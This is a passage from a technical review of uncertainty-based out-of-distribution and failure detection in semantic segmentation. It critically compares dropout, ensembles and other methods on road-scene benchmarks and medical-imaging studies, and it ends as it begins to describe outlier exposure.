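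Evidence conflicts on whether such methods can replace sampling. *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the usual constraint on the architecture and instead compares features with a set of learned prototypes. It reports results competitive with deep ensembles on tasks that include segmentation. But *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS* (2022) cites a study in which single-network methods of this type were less reliable than typical Bayesian ones, both under distribution shift and in segmentation.

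Li and colleagues also object to feature-based detection. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard measure of distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In larger ImageNet models, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information no real detector has in advance. Even this classifier could not completely separate the hardest sets. Where some separation was possible, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the distance method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer would need to know what kind of unknown object to expect before choosing them.

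## Road scenes: how well variance finds unknown objects

Kendall and Gal ran an early test of whether epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images. They trained a network on CamVid, a set of street scenes with 11 classes, and tested it on other CamVid images and on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs. They used dropout after every convolutional layer and ran each image through the network 50 times. The epistemic variance, averaged over all pixels, was 0.00136 on CamVid and 0.0118 on NYUv2, almost nine times as high.

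More training data did not remove the gap. With only a quarter of the street images, the variance was 0.00196 on the streets and 0.0109 indoors. Quadrupling the data lowered the variance on familiar scenes and slightly raised it on unfamiliar ones, as a detector requires. By contrast, OOD detection with Li and colleagues' linear layer got worse as the training set grew. But in a companion experiment with networks that estimate the distance to each pixel, the same increase in training data cut the variance on the indoor photographs by two thirds, to below the variance that the network with less data had shown on familiar images.

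Kendall and Gal computed these figures from the logits, whereas the epistemic variance defined earlier is computed from the probabilities. Logits can vary a lot without changing the prediction. In a two-class problem, logits of 8 and 12 both give a probability above 0.999, so the variance of the logits is 4 while the variance of the probabilities is almost zero. In their segmentation results, the entropy they used to measure aleatoric uncertainty rose from 0.111 on the streets to 0.264 indoors, although they conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.

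### From whole datasets to single objects

A dataset's average variance can rise ninefold even if most of the unfamiliar pixels have the same variance as most familiar ones. For example, if 5% of street pixels lie on object outlines and have a variance of 0.0272, and all other pixels have zero variance, the average is 0.00136, as in the experiment. If cluttered rooms contain more outlines, which cover 43% of the pixels and have the same variance, the indoor average is 0.0117, very close to the measured value. But the other 57% of indoor pixels still have zero variance, like most street pixels. The AUROC for telling indoor pixels from street pixels is therefore only 0.69, and any threshold low enough to flag 95% of the indoor pixels also flags every street pixel.

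The invented numbers only illustrate possibilities consistent with the average. The indoor photographs were entirely unfamiliar, whereas a box that has fallen off a lorry fills a small part of an otherwise normal street. A real detector has to distinguish the box from the kerbs, signposts and distant cars around it. Testing this requires images with the unknown object's pixels marked.

### Fishyscapes

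In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) provided images with unknown objects for testing networks trained on Cityscapes. For one test set, they pasted dogs, sofas, boats and other objects into Cityscapes images. Another contains real photographs of small items placed on roads in housing areas, industrial areas and car parks.

A dropout network measured disagreement as the mutual information at each pixel. On the pasted objects, this score reached an AP of 48.7%, against 15.4% for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. On the real objects, the figures were 9.8% and 2.9%. Scoring by disagreement roughly tripled the AP in both cases and required no examples of unknown objects in training.

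Much of the drop in AP from 48.7% on the pasted set to 9.8% on the real one comes from the size of the objects. Random guessing gives an AP of 2.5% on the pasted set and 0.3% on the real one, so the dropout network did about 19 times better than guessing on the first and 33 times better on the second. The real photographs were still harder as measured by FPR95, which was 38.5% on them and 15.5% on the pasted set. Blum and colleagues point out that the real streets look different from those in Cityscapes, and that several methods produced false alarms there.

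Variance gave more stable results than feature density on a third test set, which used objects from the web. Between March and June 2019, the team improved the way it blended these objects into the scene. The dropout network's AP changed little, from 52.1% to 54.7%, but the AP of the strongest detector in March, which measured the density of the network's features, fell from 78.9% to 41.9%.

However, the dropout network segmented images less accurately than the ordinary network. The usual measure of segmentation accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The ordinary network had an mIoU of 80.3%, and the dropout network 73.8%. The gap was wider on a mixture of foggy streets and streets from around the world, where the ordinary network had an mIoU of 45.5%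 and the dropout network 30.3%. Dropout is not the only possible cause, because Blum and colleagues built the dropout network on a smaller version of the backbone, the part that extracts features from the image.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Two years later, Chan and colleagues got much worse results in their benchmark. The table gives AP in per cent, with FPR95 in brackets. Softmax confidence is the simplest score, one minus the largest class probability from a single network. The values for guessing follow from the share of unknown pixels in each set. LostAndFound is the collection of real road hazards from which Blum and colleagues took their images. Its column covers the test split, excluding images in which people or bicycles count as hazards.

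| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes validation images (real objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14.4 (95) | 0.3 (95) | 0.8 (95) | 0.3 (95) |
| Softmax confidence | 28.0 (72.0) | 15.7 (16.6) | 30.1 (33.2) | 5.6 (40.5) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 (69.5) | 3.7 (50.6) | 36.2 (36.0) | 14.4 (47.8) |
| Deep ensemble | 17.7 (91.1) | 1.1 (77.2) | 2.9 (82.0) | 0.3 (90.4) |

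On RoadAnomaly21, dropout did no better than softmax confidence, and the ensemble performed close to chance. On RoadObstacle21, both did much worse than softmax confidence. When scored by obstacle instead of by pixel, with an overlap threshold of 0.5, the dropout detector found 13 of the 388 obstacles and raised 2,784 false alarms in 327 images. Softmax confidence also did poorly, finding 62 obstacles and raising 1,503 false alarms.

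Dropout was also slow, taking 19.7 seconds per image on the team's hardware, compared with 1.2 seconds for softmax confidence. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 270 metres in 19.7 seconds.

### How much of the failure is due to variance?

The table's comparison of softmax confidence with dropout is less informative than it appears, because Chan and colleagues ran them on different networks. Softmax confidence came from a newer model with an mIoU of 90.3% on Cityscapes, while dropout used the older type of network from Fishyscapes, which they list at 80.3%. That figure may be too high for the dropout network, since Blum and colleagues measured 80.3% without dropout and only 73.8% with it.

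The older network seems to have been a particular handicap on RoadObstacle21, which includes snow and unfamiliar road surfaces. Chan and colleagues used the same type of network for two other detectors that don't use sampling. One measured feature density, and the other had an extra output class trained on the regions that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled. Both beat softmax confidence on RoadAnomaly21, with APs of 37.5% and 36.8%, but did worse than it on RoadObstacle21, with 0.8% and 9.2%. Since these two scores and the sampling-based one all fail on the same images, the type of network they share is a likely cause. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because another method reached 37.2% on RoadObstacle21 with a segmentation network that was no more accurate (79.9% mIoU), although it also used other trained components.

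Both benchmark papers also print the formula for mutual information with the wrong sign, so that it adds the average entropy of the individual passes instead of subtracting it. This may be only a typing error, and the published scores do not show whether the code has the same error. If it does, the detector gave higher scores to ambiguous pixels than to pixels where the networks disagreed. At pixel A in the earlier table, the kerb where all four networks gave road a probability of 0.5, the score would be 2 bits instead of 0. At pixel B, where the networks contradicted one another, it would be 1.29 bits instead of 0.71.

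The paper does not give the number of dropout passes. The dropout detector's running time of 19.7 seconds would fit about ten, since the detector with the extra output class took 2.0 seconds for a single pass through the same type of network. The paper also does not specify the ensemble's network or number of members, only that the members share an architecture and start from different weights. The ensemble's AP on the Fishyscapes images equals that of guessing, although a single ordinary network does far better there using only its largest probability. This poor result seems more likely to come from a fault in this ensemble, or in how the team scored it, than from a property of ensembles in general.

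Fishyscapes is a fairer comparison because both of its networks belong to the same family, and there dropout clearly beat the softmax scores. RoadObstacle21 is therefore weak evidence that variance is worse than softmax confidence. But neither benchmark shows that variance works well enough to use. On real photographs in both benchmarks, dropout flagged at least 36% of the ordinary pixels when it caught 95% of the unknown ones (the FPR95).

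Brosch and colleagues still repeat the 2021 ensemble results unchanged in their 2026 comparison, and almost any new method looks good compared with those results.

### Votes among Gaussian mixtures

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) used the same backbone for every detector, which removes the main flaw of the 2021 comparison. They worked with street scans from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and converted each scan into an image 64 pixels high and 1,024 wide. The network learned 19 classes. The OOD data was a leftover class of uncommon objects, such as bins, placards and animals, which they kept out of training.

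Their method replaces the usual softmax layer with a mixture of two Gaussian distributions for each class. The network computes 32 features for each pixel, and each mixture models how the features of its class are distributed. The method assigns a pixel to the class that makes its features most likely. Since the data do not determine the means and variances of the Gaussians exactly, the method draws 20 sets of values from their posterior distribution and classifies the pixel once with each set. The OOD score is the entropy of the 20 results. It is 0 bits if they are all the same, 0.29 bits if one differs, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two classes.

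Such votes should become less stable far from the training data. If a class's variance rises by 10%, its log density increases by about 0.13 at two standard deviations from the mean, but by about 4.5 at ten. For a pixel far from every class, the winning class can therefore depend heavily on which values the method happened to draw.

| Detector | Score | AUROC (%) | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
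| Single network | Softmax confidence | 70.41 | 10.90 | 76.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Predictive entropy | 73.64 | 13.65 | 75.92 |
| Deep ensemble | Predictive entropy | 73.03 | 16.14 | 76.48 |
| One Gaussian mixture per class | Entropy | 87.62 | 26.14 | 48.84 |
| 20 sampled sets of mixtures | Disagreement between votes | 91.06 | 37.67 | 40.14 |

Much of the improvement over the softmax ensemble comes from modelling where the features of each class lie, though disagreement also helps. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner present the result as showing that epistemic uncertainty outperforms predictive entropy, but their method changes the classifier as well as the score. The fourth row lets us separate the two changes. Switching from the softmax ensemble to a single set of Gaussian mixtures, without sampling, raises AUROC by 14.6 percentage points, and sampling adds another 3.4. For AP the contributions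 are more even, at 10.0 and 11.5 points.

Dropout and the ensemble also produce disagreement, but the study never scores them by it, so it lacks the most direct test of variance. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner argue that mutual information is undefined for OOD inputs, because aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning where the training data have no density. This is defensible in theory, but mutual information can still be computed from any set of softmax outputs, and both camera benchmarks used it. The table therefore shows that averaging several softmax networks gains little over one network when predictive entropy is the score, but not how well their disagreement would have performed.

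Disagreement between votes is also cruder than epistemic variance, because votes don't show how close each decision was. Suppose ten samples give road a probability of 0.51 and ten give it 0.49. The epistemic variance is only 0.0001, but the vote splits ten to ten and the score is 1 bit. An ordinary boundary between two classes can therefore look like an unknown object. The study found false alarms on thin structures and on misclassified fences, poles and cyclists, and the method still flagged 40% of ordinary pixels to catch 95% of the OOD ones.

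Two objections from the theory also apply here. All 20 samples share the same features, and more training scans narrow the posterior from which the samples are drawn.

### Evidence trained with a Wasserstein loss

The evidential networks of Brosch and colleagues measure the total evidence from a single pass, not disagreement. Their 2026 work changed the training. The common squared-error loss pushes the network towards complete certainty. They relied mainly on a Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement of probability, counting both amount and distance, needed to turn one distribution into another. Because they treat all wrong classes as equally far from the right one, the basic loss is one minus the probability of the right class. They kept a smaller squared-error term because training was sometimes slower and less accurate without it.

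Results vary widely between datasets. With one fixed setting, AP was 57.9% on RoadAnomaly21, about twice that of softmax confidence, and 62.9% on LostAndFound. On RoadObstacle21 it was only 7.1%, compared with 15.7% for softmax confidence and 28.4% for softmax entropy. On this dataset the evidential network beats only dropout and the ensemble, whose scores are the doubtful ones from 2021. These results, from Brosch and colleagues' own table, contradict their conclusion that their gains are particularly clear on RoadObstacle21.

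Small changes in training can also greatly affect detection. With the first-order version of the loss, raising the weight of the squared-error term from 0.40 to 0.50 cut the AP on RoadObstacle21 from 30.7% to 12.2%. A developer would have to choose that weight without knowing which value works best on unknown objects.

The second-order loss also made segmentation less accurate. On DeepLabV3+, the convolutional network used in these comparisons, mIoU was 80.1% with ordinary training, but averaged 56.1% with the second-order loss and never reached 63%. Any improvement in finding unknown objects therefore came with more mislabelling of known ones. SegFormer, a newer transformer network, kept nearly all its accuracy, falling from 84.0% to about 80.6%. Its best APs were also higher on most sets, at 64.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 42.1% on RoadObstacle21. These APs are the highest that any of many training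 settings achieved on the test images, so they overstate what a developer could expect on new roads.

### Where the best detectors stand

Stronger detectors existed well before these results. In the 2021 comparison by Chan and colleagues, a network trained to give high entropy on auxiliary outliers already reached an AP of 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 85.1% on RoadObstacle21. Brosch and colleagues left methods of this type out of their comparison, which covers only scores that need no outlier data. The successors they describe include Mask2Anomaly, which applies outlier training to transformer networks, and newer detectors that build on large pretrained vision and language models. Some detectors still use uncertainty, such as UNO, which combines an uncertainty estimate with a score learned from synthetic outliers.

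Some methods that used no outlier data did better than sampling. In image resynthesis, a second network generates a picture of the scene from the predicted label map alone, and a third network detects where this picture differs from the original photograph. The method reached 52.3% on RoadAnomaly21 and 37.2% on RoadObstacle21. A related method, for roads only, repaints the road patch by patch and compares the result with the original. It reached 52.6% on RoadObstacle21, although its FPR95 of 47.1% means that it missed some obstacles almost completely.

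Resynthesis can find objects that variance cannot. The four networks agreed that the tree stump at pixel C was road. A picture generated from the label "road" would show tarmac there, but the photograph shows a stump.

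## Medical scans: how well variance flags unsuitable images

Since a hospital usually needs one answer per scan, detectors combine the scores of all the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) into a single number. That number can be used for OOD detection or for failure detection, which means finding bad segmentations, whatever their cause. When a hospital installs a new make of scanner, every scan from it may be OOD, yet the network may segment most of them well. The network can also fail on a scan from the old scanner because a tumour's shape is hard to segment.

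*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, which covers brain, heart, prostate, lung and kidney scans, found that the best method depended on whether the task was OOD detection or failure detection. One detector measured how far a scan's features lay from those of the training scans. It came first at OOD detection on most datasets but was not among the best at failure detection, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about the other.

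### Pelvic scans in radiotherapy

The most favourable results come from radiotherapy, where staff need outlines of the target and surrounding organs to plan the radiation dose. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net, the standard network for medical segmentation, to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum. They trained and validated it on 151 magnetic resonance (MR) scans from 26 patients. At test time they ran each scan through the network 50 times with dropout and averaged the mutual information over the whole scan.

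The familiar test set contained 65 scans from 10 other patients. The OOD set contained one scan from each of 10 healthy volunteers, taken with different scanner settings (a different MR sequence) that change the contrast between tissues. Every OOD scan had a higher average variance than every familiar scan.

Flagging these scans would have been useful because the network segmented them much less accurately. The usual measure of accuracy in medical segmentation is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two masks divided by the sum of their sizes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. The mean score fell from 0.86 to 0.65 for the prostate, from 0.95 to 0.78 for the bladder and from 0.87 to 0.64 for the rectum.

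However, the shift was obvious. A different sequence changes the brightness of tissue throughout the scan, and the file's header normally records the sequence, so a hospital could catch this mistake without measuring uncertainty. The volunteers also had healthy prostates and, unlike the patients, had not followed a drinking schedule that fills the bladder before treatment, so the study cannot separate the effect of contrast from that of anatomy, as van Lente and colleagues acknowledge. With only ten detections out of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 69% to 100%. Perfect separation shows that a suitable threshold existed for these scans, but it doesn't show that anyone had chosen it beforehand.

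Teichmann, Datar and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Integrating Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation into the Radiotherapy Workflow*, did choose a threshold beforehand and used epistemic variance itself. They trained eight networks on 679 pelvic CT scans, using each scan to train four of them. Running every network four times with dropout gave 32 predictions per voxel. For each of six organs, they computed the variance of these predictions, filtered out the variance along the organ's boundary, and summed the rest.

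The researchers combined each scan's six scores by computing its Mahalanobis distance from the average training scan. This distance accounts for how much each score normally varies and which scores tend to rise together. They scored each training scan with only the four networks that had not been trained on it, since networks tend to agree on their own training data. If the six scores follow a normal distribution, the squared distance exceeds 10.64 for 10% of familiar scans. They used this value as the threshold, so they needed no OOD scans to set it. (The paper's formula gives the distance without squaring it, but 10.64 is the cutoff for the squared distance.)

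With this threshold, the detector passed 19 of 20 ordinary scans. It flagged 12 of 13 scans with hip implants and 10 of 12 scans from brachytherapy, a treatment in which an applicator inside the body pushes the organs out of shape. The AUROC for both OOD groups together was 0.95.

In one of the implant scans, a single ordinary network made confident errors around the implant, but the variance there was high. As at pixel B, the networks' predictions differed, which exposed errors that could not have been detected from softmax confidence.

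The study did not compare variance with any simpler method. Metal is much brighter than bone on a CT scan, so a search for extremely bright voxels might also have found the implants. The distorted anatomy in the brachytherapy scans is a better test of what sampling adds, and the detector missed two of those twelve scans. Siemens Healthineers funded the work and employs the researchers, and its subsidiary Varian sells the segmentation product. The researchers call for comparisons on public data.

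### When a brightness histogram does better

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, compared sampling with much simpler methods. They trained networks to find lung nodules in chest CT scans and a benign tumour of the hearing nerve in brain MR scans. They built 13 tests from scans showing other diseases or body parts, scans from other scanners, and familiar scans they had artificially corrupted. For the ensemble and dropout, they took the standard deviation of five predictions at each voxel (the square root of the epistemic variance) and averaged it over the scan.

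Their own simple method, which does not use a neural network, rescales the brightness values and calculates the share of voxels in each of several brightness bands. It then compresses these shares into fewer numbers and measures the distance to the most similar training scan. Because the method discards the voxels' positions, it cannot distinguish two scans with the same mixture of dark and bright tissue, even if their anatomy differs.

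The table shows the average share of OOD scans that each score missed when the threshold let 95% of familiar scans pass. Vasiliuk and colleagues call this share the false positive rate because they treat familiar scans as the positive class. It therefore differs from the FPR95 defined earlier, although random guessing gives 95% for both.

| Score | Chest CT tests (% missed) | Brain MR tests (% missed) |
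|---|---|---|
| Brightness histogram | 43 | 8 |
| Distance between network features | 42 | 21 |
| Volume of the predicted structure | 79 | 60 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67 | 80 |
| Deep ensemble | 68 | 81 |
| Entropy of a single network | 78 | 83 |

Both sampling methods did worse on the brain scans than a score based only on the predicted tumour's size. The ensemble's AUROC for detecting healthy brains was 0.16, meaning that a healthy brain had a lower uncertainty score than an in-distribution patient's scan in about 84% of pairs.

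This result is understandable because a healthy brain has nothing to outline, so the five networks can all agree on an empty mask, which is correct. In a patient with the tumour, they draw slightly different outlines, which raises the average variance. The mean Dice score was about 0.85 both on healthy brains and on brains with a different kind of tumour, which suggests that the network usually marked nothing on either. Vasiliuk and colleagues argue that rejecting a correct empty mask should not count as a success. If the ensemble is judged as a detector of segmentation failures, it was often right not to flag these images.

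The histogram has the opposite problem of flagging scans that the network segments well. It flagged every brain scan with simulated patient movement, although the network's Dice score on these scans was 0.91, compared with 0.92 on familiar ones. It also flagged every brain scan from a different scanner, where the Dice score was 0.89. A hospital using it would send many good segmentations for review.

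The misses are more serious in other tests, where the segmentations were bad and the average disagreement did not reveal it. On abdominal CT scans, the lung network marked an average of ten false nodules per scan, and its Dice score was close to zero. The ensemble missed 93% of these scans and the histogram missed 51%. On chest scans from other scanners, the Dice score fell from 0.50 to 0.18, and the ensemble missed 90% of the scans and the histogram 88%.

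Disagreement also responds more to some kinds of image damage than to others. Zepf and colleagues compared six models that used ensembles, dropout or a Gaussian distribution over the weights, and measured disagreement as the average difference between pairs of predicted distributions. Ghosting, in which faint copies of the anatomy appear across an MR scan, raised average disagreement by at least 5% in all six models. Blurring the prostate scans raised it by that much in only one model.

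### Livers turned by 180 degrees

Rotating a scan puts every organ in the wrong place but leaves the brightness histogram unchanged. In *Comparative evaluation of uncertainty estimation and decomposition methods on liver segmentation*, Cangalovic, Thielke and Meine (2023) trained dropout networks on 32 abdominal CT scans and rotated 33 test scans by 180 degrees. They split the uncertainty over 20 dropout passes into an aleatoric part and mutual information. On the rotated scans, the average mutual information rose considerably and the aleatoric part fell slightly. This is what the theory predicts, since rotating a scan does not make its labels noisier.

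But the networks also confidently segmented the spleen, probably because the rotation had moved it to where the liver normally lies. Uncertainty appeared around the edge of the spleen but not inside it, so a doctor who looked only at uncertain regions would see only the outline of the wrong organ flagged. The researchers reported average uncertainties, not detection rates, so their results do not show how many rotated scans an uncertainty threshold would have flagged.

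They also found that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the network was trained. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the liver's boundary had high aleatoric uncertainty and much less epistemic uncertainty. With Dice loss, which rewards overlap directly, the pattern reversed. Dice loss is known to make networks overconfident, so each network draws a sharp edge, but in a different place. A boundary voxel then resembles pixel B instead of pixel A. Medical teams often include Dice loss because it improves segmentation, so using only epistemic uncertainty may not remove boundary noise from their scores.

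### Uncertain voxels and failed patients

Boundary noise matters even more in failure detection, because every scan has boundaries but only some have serious errors. Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020) studied this in *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*. They used scans from 285 patients, including 100 for training and 160 for testing. All the scans came from the same collection, so the test involved no deliberate distribution shift. The main score was predictive entropy, which they calculated for a single network, several versions of dropout and an ensemble of ten networks.

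Over the whole test set, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were correct about 70% of the time. But in segmenting the whole tumour, the methods were underconfident for 39% of patients and overconfident for 25%, and these errors cancelled out in the total. The uncertain regions also overlapped poorly with the actual errors, with a Dice score of at most 0.44 for any method. Jungo and colleagues therefore warn against using the uncertainty of single voxels to guide corrections.

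Combining the voxels' uncertainties gave a useful warning about the patient, but only when done with some care. A segmentation counted as failed if its Dice score was lower than the typical agreement between human experts. The plain average of the uncertainties predicted failure about as well as guessing. For the enhancing part of the tumour, which takes up contrast agent, it did worse than guessing, because higher uncertainty tended to accompany better segmentations.

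They then extracted 102 shape and texture features from each uncertainty map and trained a random forest (a set of decision trees) to predict the Dice score from them. This separated failed from successful segmentations much better. One of the two most important features was how closely the uncertain region resembled a sphere. A successful segmentation usually leaves a thin rim of uncertainty around the tumour, and this rim is far from spherical. A compact uncertain lump is more likely to be tissue that the network could not identify.

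A learned method of this kind needs scans with known correct segmentations, and it can perform poorly when few are available. In *Comparative Benchmarking*, random forests improved failure detection on most datasets but did badly on the prostate scans, which had only 26 cases for training and validation.

### Comparing whole masks

The method that did best in that benchmark requires no extra training. Five networks each produce a finished mask of the scan, and the detector averages the Dice scores between all ten pairs of masks. Low average overlap means the networks disagree, so the scan goes to a human.

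This pairwise overlap is closely related to epistemic variance. Suppose two networks produce masks of a and b voxels and disagree about d voxels. Their overlap is (a + b − d)/2, so the Dice score is 1 − d/(a + b). At each disputed voxel, one mask has the value 1 and the other 0, which gives a variance of 0.25. The variance summed over the scan, V, is therefore d/4, and:

**1 − Dice = 4V/(a + b)**

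One minus the overlap equals the summed variance of the finished masks, divided by the size of the segmented structure and multiplied by a constant. With more than two masks of similar size, the two quantities are still roughly proportional.

Dividing by size changes which scans look suspicious. Suppose two networks outline a square organ 100 pixels wide in a 2D image, and their outlines differ only by a shift of one pixel. They disagree on 200 pixels, so V is 50. In another image with the same dimensions, one network finds a square structure 12 pixels wide and the other finds nothing. They disagree on 144 pixels, so V is only 36. Summed or averaged variance therefore ranks the harmless shift as more uncertain than the missing structure. The Dice scores are 0.99 for the shift and 0 for the missing structure, so Dice ranks the missing structure as more uncertain, as a doctor would want.

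Using finished masks also removes some boundary noise. If one network gives a voxel a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, both include it in the mask, and the difference disappears. The entropy of a boundary on which all the networks agree disappears too. However, two networks at 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing completely. Small structures can also look worse than they are, because the same one-pixel shift lowers the overlap to 0.90 for a square 10 pixels wide. If every mask is empty, the formula divides zero by zero, so the developer has to decide how to treat such a scan.

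The benchmark scored failure detection with the area under the risk-coverage curve. Risk is one minus the true Dice score. The system accepts scans from most to least confident, and the researchers record the average risk of the accepted scans after each one. The score is the mean of these averages. For three scans with a risk of 0.05 and one with a risk of 0.85, the score is 0.10 if the detector ranks the bad scan last and 0.25 on average if the order is random.

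By this measure, an ensemble with pairwise overlap ranked first overall, and dropout with pairwise overlap was a close second. On the lung and kidney datasets, the ensemble beat the average entropy of a single network by more than 0.1. Part of that gap reflects the ensemble's better segmentations, but pairwise overlap also beat other ways of summarising the same ensemble's uncertainty, so the choice of summary matters too. The ranking changed little when failure was defined by the distance between surfaces instead of by Dice, which suggests that pairwise overlap did not rank well merely because it is also based on Dice.

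This comparison used entropies as pixel scores, so the benchmark does not show how pairwise overlap compares with epistemic variance divided by organ size. The formula above suggests that the two should often give similar rankings.

Comparing masks works when networks fail in different ways, and there is evidence that they often do. Petrov, Malik and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Ensembles Are Robust to Occasional Catastrophic Failures of Individual DNNs*, trained ensembles to segment 21 organs and structures in CT scans. On about 12% of test images, at least one network's result was among the worst 5%. The ensemble avoided such a result on 68% to 100% of these images, depending on how accuracy was measured.

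The same finding implies some false alarms. Suppose four networks overlap with one another at 0.97 and a fifth overlaps with each of them at only 0.20. The average over the ten pairs drops to 0.66, but the final segmentation may be fine because the four that agree outvote the fifth. It is more dangerous when the networks agree on a wrong segmentation. In one kidney scan from the benchmark, they agreed on a region outside the kidneys and their tumours, so the overlap stayed high and the failure went unnoticed.

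### A liver model in clinical use

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tested six detectors on a model already in use at a cancer centre in Houston. It used routine scans from 400 patients in the centre's database and from 100 patients scanned at 69 external sites in 7 countries. Three readers, two of them radiologists, rated each segmentation. A segmentation counted as a failure if most of the readers thought at least 10% of the liver slices needed editing. There were 13 failures in the internal set and 5 in the external set.

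Three of the detectors use only the model's final output. The other three use the disagreement among the model's five networks. They add very little computing time because the model already runs these networks to produce its segmentation. Bennett and colleagues introduced one of these three, pairwise surface overlap, which compares the surfaces of two masks and counts the points that lie within 2 mm of each other, so small variations in the outline have no effect. In the table, sensitivity is the share of failures that a detector flagged, and specificity is the share of good segmentations that it passed.

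| Detector | Internal sensitivity | Internal specificity | External sensitivity | External specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Energy (computed from the logits) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Softmax confidence with rescaled logits | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise overlap | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
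| Pairwise surface overlap | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

All three measures of disagreement caught more failures than the scores based on the final output. The mask comparisons raised far fewer false alarms than the ensemble's voxel uncertainty. On the internal set, voxel uncertainty flagged 10 of the 13 failures along with about 143 good segmentations, while surface overlap flagged all 13 along with about 46 good ones. Bennett and colleagues do not give the formula for the voxel score, so it may or may not be the variance. Its threshold of 0.0002 suggests that it is averaged over the whole scan, most of which is background.

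The perfect sensitivities were measured on very few failures. The preprint reports their confidence interval as 1.00 to 1.00 because the team estimated it by resampling the observed cases. If a detector caught all 13 failures, it also catches every failure in any resample. An exact binomial interval runs from 75% to 100% for the internal set and from 48% to 100% for the external one. Surface overlap's sensitivity did not differ significantly from that of the other two measures of disagreement, but its AUROC was significantly higher.

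The thresholds worked less well on scans from other hospitals. For surface overlap, AUROC was 0.97 on the internal scans and 1.00 on the external ones, so the detector still ranked failures above successes. But specificity fell from 0.88 to 0.77 because a larger share of the good external segmentations scored above the threshold. The external scans came from 31 scanner models, compared with 10 for the internal scans, and typically had thinner slices. The networks' predictions apparently differed more on these scans, even when the final segmentation was usable.

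The team had set its thresholds on a separate group of 400 patients, in which one radiologist found 52 failures. Bennett and colleagues point out that setting thresholds requires failures from the place where the model will run, and that updating the model may require collecting new ones. At the failure rate of the internal test set, finding another 52 would mean reviewing about 1,600 scans.

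## Training a segmentation network on auxiliary outliers

Collecting dozens of real failures at one hospital takes a lot of reviewing, but photographs of things a network was never meant to recognise are easy to find. In outlier exposure, engineers use such photographs as an auxiliary outlier set. They train the network on this set alongside the normal data, so that it responds to the outliers in a distinctive way, usually with low confidence. They hope it will respond the same way to unknown objects that appear in neither set.

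Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and tested it on whole-image and text classifiers. They continued training already trained image classifiers with the normal loss on familiar images plus a second loss, weighted by half, on the outliers. The second loss is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from a huge collection of small web pictures, from which they had removed the CIFAR images. FPR95, averaged over several unfamiliar test sets, fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 63.5% to 28.2% for a place classifier. A house-number classifier learned to detect emojis, although all its training outliers were natural photographs.

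Earlier that year, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) had used auxiliary outliers for segmentation in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*. They first tried mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout, with poor results. They then trained a separate network only to distinguish road scenes from everything else, using more than a million ImageNet photographs as the outliers and treating every pixel in them as an outlier.

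They tested the detector on WildDash, a set of difficult road images that also contains a few indoor scenes and other unsuitable pictures. With five altered road images left out, a version trained with WildDash validation images as familiar data reached an AP of 96.2%, against 17.6% for softmax confidence. When Cityscapes was the only familiar set, AP was 32.1%, because the detector flagged every WildDash image. It also flagged 94% of the pixels in Vistas, a more varied collection of road scenes. All the Cityscapes images come from the same camera, so a network can separate them from ImageNet without learning anything about objects.

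Training on whole photographs has another weakness. In the examples the team shows, the detector missed animals pasted into road scenes. None of its training images had contained both familiar and unfamiliar pixels. A version trained on outliers pasted into road scenes traced the animals' shapes accurately.

### One training step

Most later work uses pasting. In *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) take their outliers from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. They exclude every photograph that contains an object from a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, which leaves 46,751 photographs.

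Suppose one of these photographs shows a sofa. A mask m has the value 1 on the sofa's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the training image is:

**new image = (1 − m) × street image + m × COCO image**

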